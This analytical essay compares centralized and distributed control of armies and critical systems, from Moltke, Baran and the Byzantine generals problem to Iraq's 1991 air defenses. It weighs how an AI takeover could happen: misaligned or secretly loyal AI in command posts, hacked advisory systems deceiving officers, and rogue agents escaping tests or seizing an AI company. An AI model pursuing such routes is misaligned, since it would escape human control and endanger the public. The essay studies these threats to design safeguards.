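# Centralized and Distributed Control of Military and Critical Systems, and Their Exposure to AI Takeover

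## What centralized and distributed control mean

Command and control, or C2, is the authority, people, procedures and communications a commander uses to direct forces. Power companies and pipeline operators do much the same from control rooms, where a few people run equipment across a whole region. A node in either kind of system is any person, headquarters, computer or AI system that receives, makes or passes on orders. Under centralized control, one or a few nodes can direct most of the system. Under distributed control, many nodes each direct a small part and can act without the center.

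An air force with ten bases could centralize control by having a single headquarters plan every flight, with computers there that send orders to every aircraft. It could instead distribute control by letting each base commander plan that base's flights. An AI system at a headquarters might stop serving its owners because it is compromised, meaning that an outsider or insider has made it serve their own aims, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such a system could direct every aircraft if control is centralized, but only a tenth of them if control is distributed among the ten bases.

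That looks like a strong case for distribution, and the same intuition underlies the argument that someone could seize an automated army from a single point. The main fear is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize enough power that people can no longer overrule them. No AI has seized an army or a power grid, so the evidence has to come from military doctrine, the mathematics of networks, and cases that test parts of the question.

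### Three things the word can mean

People use "centralized" for three properties, and a system can have one without the others. The first is who has the authority to make decisions. The second is whether all orders and reports pass through a hub or can go around it. The third is how widely nodes share software, suppliers, passwords and other credentials.

A fleet whose captains decide for themselves but talk through a single satellite has distributed authority and centralized message paths. A mesh of radio relays with no hub can carry one general's orders, which combines centralized authority with distributed message paths. If one company maintains the software at ten bases, an intruder at that company may be able to reach them all, even if each base has its own commander and a separate communication line. Privately owned machines that obey their manufacturer's remote off switch have the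 same weakness, since an intruder at the manufacturer may be able to turn them all off.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several nodes fail at once because they share a part, a supplier, a password or a flaw. The risk is easy to overlook because neither a command chart nor a cable map shows these shared dependencies.

Some planners deliberately centralize one property and distribute another. *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (2026), a summary by the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research group, of a paper by Major Gregory Galey of the U.S. Air Force, describes a proposal to give everyone the same picture of the battle and let subordinate commanders judge what to do about it. Galey's historical examples include the Battle of Britain. This arrangement could plausibly speed up decisions, but all the commanders would depend on the common picture. If someone falsified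 it, commanders with separate authority may all make the same mistake at about the same time.

### Who may decide

Armies distributed decisions long before they had electronic networks, because distant commanders know too little. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau looked for a way to run large armies over wide battlefields. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted what Germans call *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. The commander sets a goal, supplies the means and fixes a time, and the subordinate decides how to reach the goal. Moltke thought no plan held with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He also thought a commander who kept intervening spoiled the work of others and ran out of time for his own. The German army wrote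 these ideas into its regulations in 1888.

*Mission Command* (2019) traces the U.S. Army's approach to this tradition and defines mission command as an approach to C2 that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation." The reasoning, which comes from Moltke, is that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat or could keep up with the number of them. How much a commander leaves to subordinates depends on the task. Commanders tightly control a river crossing or an air assault because many units must coordinate closely, but they leave more room for initiative in a pursuit. Commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for the result.

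The German version required subordinates to adapt to what they saw, even where that meant departing from earlier instructions. Its inventors did not have capture in mind, but this requirement could help expose it. An officer who knows the purpose of an operation, and may depart from orders that no longer serve it, has some chance of noticing when headquarters sends an order that makes no sense, unlike a unit that knows only its latest instruction.

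The U.S. Navy uses command by negation, which allied navies call command by veto. The senior tactical officer assigns whole areas of the fight, such as air and missile defense or antisubmarine warfare, to subordinate commanders. In *Joint Maritime Operations* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff direct those subordinates to act without delay and keep the senior officer informed. The senior officer steps in only to object, so subordinates can treat silence as consent. Strikes on land targets and some other operations stay under the senior officer's close control. Because ships fight far apart and threats arrive fast, the Navy plans its responses beforehand and does not make captains wait for permission.

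For more than 45 years, the U.S. Air Force's rule was "centralized control, decentralized execution." A central air staff planned and directed the campaign, and crews decided how to carry it out. In 2021, the Air Force changed the wording to "centralized command, distributed control, decentralized execution." *Distributed Control* (Coleman, 2023) calls the change radical, while Mulgund's *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower* treats it as an evolution of the old rule.

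The middle term, distributed control, has changed. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) uses it to mean that the air component commander, who leads the air forces in a theater, gives subordinate commanders the authority to plan, prepare, execute and assess operations. The commander may delegate this authority as far down as a wing. Decentralized execution delegates less authority. The officer who leads a large formation on a mission can change tasks in the air, but acts on the superior's authority and does not command the units taking part. The Air Force says distributed control allows faster action when conditions change quickly and avoids relying only on theater headquarters, which would give an enemy a target.

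Mulgund's milder description fits practice better. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges in the same publication that it uses distributed control only under certain conditions, and that central control through the theater's air operations center remains "the preferred C2 method." The service's basic doctrine, *The Air Force*, still describes airpower as "centrally controlled by an Airman" alongside the newer wording. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists neither publication among the revisions of 1 May 2026. The 2025 text also calls for "a standard suite of platforms and systems" from the wing up to the theater. This is reasonable because commanders need compatible equipment to take over one another's work, but it makes their platforms and systems more alike even as authority is distributed.

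Technology can also pull authority back to the center without a change in doctrine. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) argue that a leader who can watch a squad in real time will be tempted to direct it, and will turn from a coach into a chess player. They argue from history and from how networks work, and don't measure how often this happens. Their argument is a reason to examine what a headquarters is technically able to order, even where doctrine leaves the decision to others.

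All these doctrines give subordinates discretion so that they can act quickly, use what they know and keep fighting when communications fail. A headquarters that still functions but sends orders from someone who has taken control of it is a different danger. Delegation protects against this only to the extent that units can refuse those orders or operate without them.

### How messages travel

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a U.S. research institute, studied how several hundred communication stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack. His *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compared three layouts. A centralized network is a star with every station tied to one hub, so destroying the hub cuts off communication among all the stations. A decentralized network is a set of smaller stars joined together, so an attacker must destroy a few hubs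 to break it. A distributed network is a mesh in which each station connects to its neighbors and there is no hub.

Baran used "redundancy level" to measure how heavily linked a mesh was. Level one is the smallest number of links that still joins every station, and level two is twice that number. In simulations of an 18-by-18 grid of 324 stations, Baran raised each station's chance of destruction in steps from zero to one and counted the stations that were intact and still connected to the largest surviving group. This measure is strict because it counts smaller, cut-off groups as lost.

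With about three times the minimum number of links, a redundancy level of three, the mesh could survive very heavy attacks and lose few stations beyond those the weapons destroyed. Baran thought three or four times the minimum would be enough even for the worst attacks, and adding more links gained little. Each network held together up to some level of damage but quickly broke apart beyond it. Losing links mattered less than losing stations. If every station was working, the links could be out of service about half the time with little effect on the network.

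Much of this strength came from letting each station choose a route after damage occurred. When Baran instead gave each pair of stations three separate routes fixed in advance, communication dropped markedly even with slightly unreliable equipment. Because the stations made routing decisions locally, the mesh had no control point for an enemy to hit.

*On Distributed Communications Networks* (Baran, 1962) states that adding elements one by one can increase a network's reliability exponentially if interference strikes each element independently. Bomb damage to widely spaced stations is close to independent, but a flaw in switching equipment that every station uses could affect them all. Baran's design relied on one standard message block throughout the network, partly to keep the switches simple. The simulations also assume that a lost station goes silent. They don't include stations that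 stay on the air and misdirect traffic, though a well-connected mesh would give such a station a path to every other.

### Nodes that lie

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies how nodes can reach agreement when some of them send false messages. It describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat, though some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. The procedure must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

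Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same plan if even one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat." Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He must obey the commander if the commander is loyal, so he has to attack. A loyal Lieutenant 2 who really was told to retreat reasons the same way and retreats, so a treacherous commander can split them.

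With a fourth general, each of the three lieutenants can tell the other two what order he received and then follow the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and so make the same decision. In general, tolerating *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals, which means four generals for one traitor and seven for two. The proof is by contradiction. If a scheme worked with fewer, three generals could each play the parts of up to *f* of them and so solve the three-general problem, which has no solution.

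The rule holds for what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages, whose content the sender fully controls. The procedure assumes that messages arrive intact, that receivers know who sent them, and that they notice when one is missing. If the generals can also sign messages in a way no one can forge, the procedure works with any number of traitors, because two contradictory orders bearing the commander's signature show that the commander is a traitor. Without signatures, ten generals guarding against three traitors may need up to 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages, according to the formula, to settle a single order.

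The guarantee secures only agreement, so a captured commander who sends the same bad order to everyone satisfies both conditions. Signatures do not prevent this, because the commander's signature is genuine. To keep a few traitors from imposing a bad plan, the generals have to pool their own observations and vote on them, which distributes decision authority as well as message paths.

The theorem covers any *f* traitors, whatever made them traitors, but it doesn't address how likely it is that there will be more than *f*. To judge that, designers need to assume that nodes fail independently. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which turned the idea into a working protocol for computers, lists what this assumption requires against a deliberate attacker. Each node should run different program code and a different operating system, and have its own administrator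 and its own root password, which gives full control of the machine.

Few organizations would accept that, and it may not be enough. According to a later review of the protocol, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), separate teams writing the same program tend to make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. If ten nodes share a flaw, all ten can be compromised at once, and no voting rule works in that case.

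### Ten sites and one flaw

A made-up example shows how much depends on independence. Suppose a single center directs a whole system and has a 10% chance of being captured over some period. Now suppose ten sites replace it, each directing a tenth of the system and each having a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that none is captured is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one is captured is about 65%. The chance that six or more are captured, which would give a captor control of most of the system, is about 0.015%, or one in 7,000.

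If there is also a 5% chance that a captor finds a flaw common to all ten sites, the chance of losing six or more rises to about 5%, more than three hundred times what it was.

| Arrangement | Some part captured | Most of the system captured | Average share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One center | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten independent sites | 65% | 0.015% | 10% |
| Ten sites, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw | 67% | 5% | 14.5% |

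Splitting the center into independent sites keeps the average loss at a tenth of the system, but replaces a small chance of losing everything with a large chance of losing a little. This is safer when a captor needs most of the system to do serious harm, as in holding a country by force, but more dangerous when a single site is enough, for instance if each site holds a weapon that could kill a city.

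The generals' rule gives a stricter test. Ten sites that vote without signatures can tolerate three traitors, so the guarantee fails if four or more sites are compromised. The chance of this is about 1.3% if the sites are independent and about 6% if they share the flaw, not far below the 10% for the single center. On these numbers, the flaw accounts for most of the remaining risk, and removing it would reduce that risk more than adding sites would.

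The percentages are invented, and a real attacker would not choose sites at random. An intruder who takes one site learns from it, which makes the next one easier to take, so the true figures would differ from those that assume independence. Defenders learn too, and if they notice the first capture, they may be able to protect the other nine sites.

### Capture, disruption and recall

Capture means gaining the ability to direct a system, while disruption means stopping or damaging it without gaining that ability. For example, jamming a headquarters disrupts it, but an intruder who can make its computers send orders that units obey has captured it.

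Lamport and colleagues warned that where a system needs extremely high reliability, it is unsafe to make the common assumption that a broken computer will stop responding and never give a wrong answer. They treated separately the case of a working machine controlled by a "malicious intelligence." A system can still give the right answer with four nodes if up to three may stop responding, but it needs ten if up to three may send false messages and messages are unsigned.

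Protection against disruption can make capture easier. A planner who fears bombing will build spare headquarters, each able to direct the whole force if the others are destroyed. Each spare is also another place from which someone could seize the whole force. If there are ten such headquarters, each with a 10% risk of capture, the 65% in the example is the chance that a captor gains control of everything. This risk is lower if each headquarters can direct only its own region, or if units require orders from more than one headquarters.

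Recall is the legitimate authority's ability to stop units or take back an order. It requires a channel that reaches every unit, and the units must obey what comes over it even when it contradicts their current orders. An attacker who captures the headquarters could use the same channel to redirect the units. Removing the channel prevents this, but it also leaves the government unable to call back a unit that has misread the situation or whose own computers are under an attacker's control.

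Command by negation also depends on such a channel. The subordinate acts unless a superior vetoes the action, so if an enemy cuts the link, the subordinate acts and no veto can arrive. Pre-delegated authority goes further by giving subordinates permission in advance to act if they lose contact with superiors. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* recommends training airmen to carry out missions when isolated from higher decision makers. Such units are hard to paralyze, but their superiors cannot recall them while they are isolated.

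Designers can limit the channel so that units accept only an order to stop over it. Anyone who captures the channel can then halt the force but not direct it. A halt may still be disastrous for an air defense network during a raid, or for a power grid in winter. Where people work beside the equipment, manual fallback lets them run the machines without the network and take them back one site at a time, if the owners have kept enough trained people there.

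## The argument that automated armies could be seized from one point

Soldiers give an army something close to a manual fallback, because they can stop obeying headquarters. Stefan Torges argues that automation could remove this protection. He makes the case in *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), written for Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. He says no single mistake, hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's militaries, because the officers and soldiers who would have to act on it can use some judgment of their own. This is truer of conventional forces than of nuclear ones, where he acknowledges that a handful of people control overwhelming force.

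### How control could collapse toward the top

An army carries out a broad order by turning it into thousands of specific ones. An order to take and hold an island, for example, becomes orders to steer a ship to certain coordinates, prepare a landing craft or fire at a particular target. Each headquarters between the top and the front divides the order it receives and passes the parts down. A general's authority gives control of the force only because the people below do this faithfully.

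Human soldiers keep a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful." So if someone corrupts a headquarters, the units below it don't automatically obey.

Officers' formal duty to refuse orders is narrow. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, points out that U.S. military doctrine clearly requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but has no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns. Someone who had captured a headquarters might not need to order anything obviously criminal. An order to stay in barracks is lawful on its face, and a coup may require nothing more of most units. Protection then depends on informal responses, such as an officer who finds the order odd and calls to ask about it.

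Torges asks what happens when machines that simply obey replace these people. This has begun at the front. In the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones, which replace human wingmen who could have hesitated or refused. Later, the human might move up a level and give a lead machine an objective, such as suppressing the air defenses in a sector, and the lead machine would work out every maneuver for a swarm. Torges sees nothing that would in principle stop this from repeating at each level of command until one person controls a fully automated force. That force would act very quickly and coherently, but it would also carry out a corrupted order without resistance.

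The danger grows well before that extreme, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. In a hypothetical army of 625 small units, five units answer to each of 125 junior commanders, five junior commanders to each of 25 senior commanders, and five senior commanders to each of five generals, who answer to a commander in chief. If every unit contains people who can refuse orders, someone who wants more than half of the army has to win over 313 units. If obedient machines replace those people, winning over 63 junior commanders is enough. Automating the junior commanders' posts as well reduces the number to 13 senior commanders, automating the senior commanders' posts reduces it to three generals, and automating the generals' posts leaves only the commander in chief.

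The example assumes, as Torges does, that the machines obey perfectly. Designers could instead build machines that refuse some orders, but 625 machines running the same model would tend to refuse or comply together, so they would provide closer to one independent check than 625.

Automation can also start in the middle of the hierarchy, rather than at the front, with the work staff officers do to turn aims into orders. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 that was given the job of building courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Even if people remain above and below such a system, they can stop acting as independent checks. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) attributes this partly to automation bias, in which officers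 defer to the machine. It also blames what it calls algorithmic monoculture, in which officers who rely on the same models lose the differences in outlook that would have let someone notice what the models miss.

Workload has a similar effect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that an operator who has to approve a thousand targeting recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 worried that people could not keep up with the machines at all (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, a chain of command has fewer working checks than people, and control may become concentrated before an army dismisses any soldiers.

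### Outsiders, insiders and misaligned systems

Torges writes that outside adversaries, insiders and misaligned systems could exploit this concentration. Some of them would still have to do much more than others to do so.

An outside adversary has to break in to a node with wide reach and keep control of it long enough to use it. That node could be a weapon, or an AI system that only advises commanders. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that adversaries could corrupt such an advisory system or mislead it with false sensor data. Officers who remain formally in charge would then act on bad advice.

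An insider already has the authority to give orders but today lacks people willing to carry them out against their own government, and obedient machines would remove the need for such people.

A misaligned system may control the node from the start because its owners put it there. It has valid credentials, so defenses that keep outsiders out do not stop it. Recovery is also harder than after a break-in, when the owners can in principle remove the intruder and reinstall clean software, because a clean copy of a misaligned system has the same aims as the original. Torges also puts catastrophic mistakes by autonomous systems under this heading, though these can happen without the system having any aims.

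Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) discusses the insider at much greater length. It starts by observing that even dictators rely on others to keep power. Mature democracies seldom have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Worldwide, more than 200 coups still succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

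Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. In the simplest, the machines openly obey one person. As tensions with a rival rise, a head of state insists that new military robots follow the commander in chief. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. In another, the machines are secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, most likely an executive at the company that developed the AI. Such a machine would look to the army just like a misaligned one, since both would have hidden aims and valid credentials, but its actions would benefit a particular person.

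The third way is hacking, though Forethought concedes that current military systems are not autonomous or common enough for a coup by this route. The risk would grow if one developer's AI designed most of an army's systems and reused software across them, because a few flaws might then leave most of them open to attack. The fourth way is to secretly build a new robot force, which does not require the existing army to automate anything.

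*Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by Omar Khursheed and a writer who posts as TurnTrout, considers the case in which the AI itself is misaligned. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, has outlined how such an AI might get into an army. In a passage quoted in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), Cotra imagines rogue agents gaining control of an AI company, including the development of its future systems, and governments and militaries then coming to depend on those systems. The army would itself buy the AI that later seized control of it, much as it would buy the secretly loyal machines in Forethought's account.

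These writers reason about military forces that do not yet exist. Two of the publications come from the same organization, Forethought, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

### Safeguards that commanders want and resist

Torges takes his remedies from nuclear command and control. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which requires cryptographic authentication and well-protected communications. Containment means limiting how much of the force any one node can reach and avoiding any single flaw common to the whole force. Soundness of command means checking the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

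He expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control against hackers and misaligned machines. Commanders often resist soundness of command because it restricts them, and it usually can't be put in place until they agree to it.

His account of the incentives is persuasive for authentication, which takes little power away from a commander. But authentication has the same weakness as signed messages in the generals' problem. It doesn't stop an insider or a misaligned system with authority to give orders, because their signatures are genuine.

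Containment is less obviously popular. In the army of 625 units, a misaligned system in one of the 25 senior posts could misdirect only 4% of the force, as long as the other 24 posts don't run the same model. Using different models means paying several suppliers and accepting equipment that works together less well, while the U.S. Air Force wants standard platforms at the wing level and above. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found in procurement data that the Defense Department increasingly directs its AI spending to a handful of technology firms. Containment also wouldn't limit the commander in chief's control of the whole force unless that person agreed to share command, and containment at that level meets the same resistance as soundness.

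Forethought recommends writing such limits into the rules. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and orders should either pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a judicial veto. Military AI should also come from more than one developer. Forethought is more hopeful than Torges about getting leaders to accept limits, because before anyone knows who will be in a position to seize power, even a powerful leader has reason to fear that someone else will be. This is a good argument for acting early, but it is weaker for any leader who is confident of staying in charge.

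Protecting against insiders also conflicts with protecting against misaligned systems. Forethought wants autonomous weapons that sometimes refuse an order even when a military leader insists it is legal, and admits that people may not trust AI to make that judgment. That distrust would be reasonable, because a misaligned system allowed to refuse orders could ignore a legitimate order to stop. Designers could let machines refuse orders to attack but not orders to stand down, although a coup plotter may want most of the army to stand down. Requiring two people to approve an attack avoids giving the machine that discretion, but takes time.

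### Steckler's objection

Jake Steckler once commanded a military company that flew attack helicopters. He thinks AI agents that escape their test environments and hack companies deserve serious concern, but doubts they are early signs of an AI overthrowing governments by force. An AI would have to want to do this and be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to give it the means. It could try to seize existing weapons, build its own, or get leaders to order their troops to stand down.

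The existing arsenal is large and scattered. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. Their equipment includes millions of small arms, tens of thousands of tactical vehicles, thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, and hundreds of warships armed with missiles. People generally guard and operate this equipment, and it has no connection to the internet. As one of hundreds of company commanders, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid, and that capturing it would have been harder still.

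Drones have not changed this yet. According to Steckler, the "AI-enabled" drones now in service mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI (software for specific tasks) rather than the general-purpose models that worry people like Cotra. Someone has to switch on a small drone before it flies, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults.

Before an AI could take over the U.S. military, the military would have to replace much of this equipment with technology that is still theoretical, and it is slow to replace even obsolete equipment. Some Army cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. Until 2019, U.S. nuclear command systems used a type of floppy disk that dates from the 1970s. Such slow change would give the rest of the world time to learn about the risks of AI.

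Steckler argues that a takeover requires an AI to get past all of these obstacles, so its chances of getting past each one must be multiplied together, though he does not call any single obstacle insurmountable. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, similarly objects that scenarios of human extinction treat the physical world as if it could be hacked like a computer. Moving the material for a machine civilization around the world takes a long time however clever the planner is, and a worldwide operation is hard to prepare in secret. This objection is stronger against scenarios in which an AI builds its own army than against those in which it takes over an army people have already automated.

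The result of the multiplication depends on whether the steps are independent. If a takeover needs five unlikely things to happen and each has a one-in-three chance regardless of the others, the chance of all five is 0.4%. If the first has a one-in-three chance but each later one is 80% likely once those before it have happened, the chance is about 14%. These numbers are invented, and the second set may be far too high. But some of Steckler's obstacles clearly share a cause. A long war against an automated enemy could speed up procurement, put machines in more command posts and make leaders less careful, all within a few years.

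### What the objection leaves standing

Steckler and Torges disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Torges describes what happens as machines replace the people who could refuse orders, and Steckler's figures show how many of those people remain. An army with crews in its tanks, guards at its armories and people operating its catapults still has the protection that Torges fears losing. Steckler's objection is very strong against the idea that an AI could seize today's U.S. military. It is weaker against Torges, who does not claim that today's army is automated. Armies do eventually change, as the cavalry did when it gave up its horses, so the objection mostly places the danger in the future.

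Torges expects concentrated control to emerge largely on its own, while Steckler gives reasons to think it would take many separate decisions over a long time. A slow process would do more than delay the risk, because each decision is a chance to install safeguards. A country that automates over thirty years can test authentication and containment on small units first, which it probably could not do if it automated in three.

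Still, the inventory of ships and bases protects less than it seems to. Disconnecting a tank from the internet keeps intruders out of the tank, but its crew still take orders from a headquarters that may be online. Procurement is also slow mainly for hardware, and software spreads faster. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has 1.5 million users, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that U.S. Central Command used the AI model Claude in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Hardware could also start to arrive sooner and with less scrutiny. The Brennan Center describes an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons, along with sharp cuts in its programs for testing them.

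One of Forethought's scenarios describes a coup that needs no automated weapons. Most officers in a human army have come to use the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of senior officers hacks it and has it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters then take the key government buildings without serious opposition. Keeping tanks offline would not prevent this. The scenario does require thousands of officers to believe the message without calling one another, which I would not take for granted in any army with working telephones.

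The size of the force also protects better against outsiders and misaligned AI systems than against insiders. A few automated battalions might seize a capital, but they can hold it only if the rest of the army stays out. A president or a well-known general could claim to be acting lawfully, and many units might wait to see who wins. A foreign hacker or a misaligned AI would have much more trouble persuading 2 million troops to do nothing, unless it could hide behind a leader they were used to obeying. Steckler's figures are also for the United States, and a small state with a few bases and a new fleet of drones might become easy to seize much sooner.

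### Whether competition forces automation

Torges thinks armies will automate because they want more capability at lower cost. Autonomous systems don't tire, freeze or panic. Once a rival adopts them, he says, an army can be forced to adopt them too. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that in wars after 2030, any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on the loop as supervisors, "will lose."

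No war has yet tested that forecast. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also expects the need for speed to push people out of the loop eventually, but he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he thought the shift would take decades. Commanders also have reason to hold back, since a weapon's errors in interpreting the battlefield can lose the battle. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that autonomy is most useful where decisions must be fast or communications have failed, but that current models are most dangerous in those same conditions, where no human can step in. ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, and argues that this would preserve military effectiveness. If ARI is right, the first army to automate everything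 may suffer from its machines' errors rather than gain an advantage.

Competition probably forces armies to automate some tasks, where a human is too slow to stop an incoming missile or too far away to steer a drone. It is much less clear that competition forces an army to put all its machines under one node. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes AI as changing the balance between centralization and decentralization across levels of command, and suggests that Western armies, with their tradition of delegating decisions, may be well placed to use it. Armies whose enemies jam radio links have good reason to buy drones that can finish a mission alone. Someone who captured the headquarters could not redirect such drones in flight, though the drones may still all run the same software.

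## Air defense networks and drones under electronic attack

An air defense network is closer to the automated army that Torges describes than most of a country's forces are, because a few command centers use computers to assign targets to many missile batteries. Attackers have targeted several such networks in war, often with electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to jam, deceive or exploit an enemy's sensors and communications. Most of these attacks disrupted the network without capturing it. An Israeli raid on Syria in 2007 may be the exception, if press reports are right.

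### How Iraq's KARI network worked

The French company Thomson-CSF began building Iraq's air defense network, KARI, in the late 1970s, and Iraq declared it fully operational in 1987. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) describes it as a hierarchy. At the bottom, more than a hundred posts sent radar and observer reports to interceptor operations centers, which guided fighters toward intruders and assigned targets to missile batteries. Five sector operations centers, four for regions of Iraq and one for occupied Kuwait, directed this work. Above them, the Air Defense Operations Center in Baghdad made the crucial decisions.

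In Baran's terms, this was a decentralized network, a set of smaller stars joined together. The Iraqis protected it well, with nodes that could switch between telephone cables and microwave radio, and centers in hardened shelters.

The designers of Iraq's air defense network had expected modest raids from Israel in the west or Iran in the east. In *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, Colonel Mandeep Singh, a former air defense gunner, puts the network's limit at 20 to 40 hostile aircraft. Coverage was weak toward Saudi Arabia, where most of the coalition's aircraft were based. Iraq had about 500 radars at roughly 100 sites, but it concentrated its missiles around a few places and left most of its airspace without radar-guided missiles. Singh counts 58 of about 120 missile batteries around Baghdad.

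Iraq also had about 8,000 antiaircraft guns. The US Air Force counts them as under the network's control but says they fired barrages in preset directions. Singh writes that they reportedly operated independently of the network. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since a crew firing into a fixed patch of sky doesn't need aircraft positions from Baghdad.

### How fast coordination failed

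The attack began at 2:38 a.m. on 17 January 1991, when American helicopters struck a group of radars near the Saudi border, according to the airpower history site Balloons to Drones. Stealth aircraft bombed command centers, and cruise missiles followed. The coalition then sent drones that looked like attacking aircraft on Iraqi screens, followed by fighter-bombers with missiles that home in on radar signals. It wanted Iraqi missile crews to learn on the first night that switching on a radar was dangerous.

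Its planners also wanted to stop the command centers from working, and cared little whether the buildings survived. Two bombs hit the sector center at Tallil in southern Iraq on the first day, and a third hit it on the second. Americans who inspected it after the war found that no bomb had broken into the operations area, but the Iraqis appeared to have abandoned the center soon after the fighting started. A center that needed no staff might have kept working, so the same approach may not succeed against automated networks.

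Singh writes that the stealth aircraft hit only nine of their 15 air defense targets in the opening attack, and that the national center in Baghdad was undamaged and still operating. Coordination still failed soon afterward. A Soviet general, V. Gorbachev, thought the coalition had overwhelmed Iraqi command within minutes, though it probably took longer. The US Air Force describes two days of strikes to blind and paralyze the network, followed by weeks of bombing to keep it from recovering. By the end of the second week, Singh writes, only three of 16 interceptor centers were reportedly fully working.

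The Iraqi Air Force and Air Defense Command described the same collapse in *A 1991 Dossier on the Role of the Iraqi Air Force* (1991), a top-secret review dated that November. According to the review, attacks on the main communication hubs and intense jamming left headquarters unable to reach their units. The command therefore switched all its command centers to decentralized control, sent orders by liaison officer, and moved headquarters staff between alternate sites to keep the enemy from finding them.

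Parts of the network kept working but were of little use. The sector center at Kirkuk, in the north, was probably never out of action for more than a few days, and some links between nodes seem to have lasted until the end of the war. But the coalition made more than 630 strikes on KARI, and in almost a quarter of them A-10 attack planes strafed remote reporting posts. As the network lost posts and radars, the surviving centers had less and less information to pass on. Raids from Turkey crossed Kirkuk's sector without losing an aircraft.

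How much a center can control therefore depends on the layers beneath it. An intruder who took over the Baghdad center on the first evening of the war might have directed missile batteries across much of Iraq, but one who took it over in the second week would have controlled very little.

### What the batteries could do alone

Iraqi commanders expected the coalition to attack communications first, so they wrote procedures for operating without communications and trained their units to follow them. They planned for some guidance centers to work under decentralized command. They also gave gun crews a system of colored lights for raising readiness, permitting fire or restraining it when the links were down.

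The lights are an early example of a recall channel that does not depend on the network. An officer with a lamp could still tell a gun crew to hold fire after commanders in Baghdad no longer could. The method was crude, since the lights reached only crews who could see them, and anyone who learned the code could have imitated them.

During the war the Iraqis moved 116 missile batteries and more than 150 radars between sites. Local groups built their own backup networks from telephone lines and ground observers, and Singh credits these networks for the fair degree of air defense that Iraq kept throughout the war. The Iraqi Air Force and Air Defense Command likewise attributed its survival as a functioning command to its preparations for decentralized operation.

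A defeated command wrote this review to explain itself to Saddam Hussein's government, and parts of it are plainly too generous. It credits Iraqi fighters with five confirmed kills, while Singh lists one coalition aircraft lost to an Iraqi fighter. Its admission that headquarters lost touch with their units is easier to believe, because the command had good reason to hide that. The American survey was written without access to Iraqi records, yet the two accounts agree that communications broke down and that the batteries kept firing.

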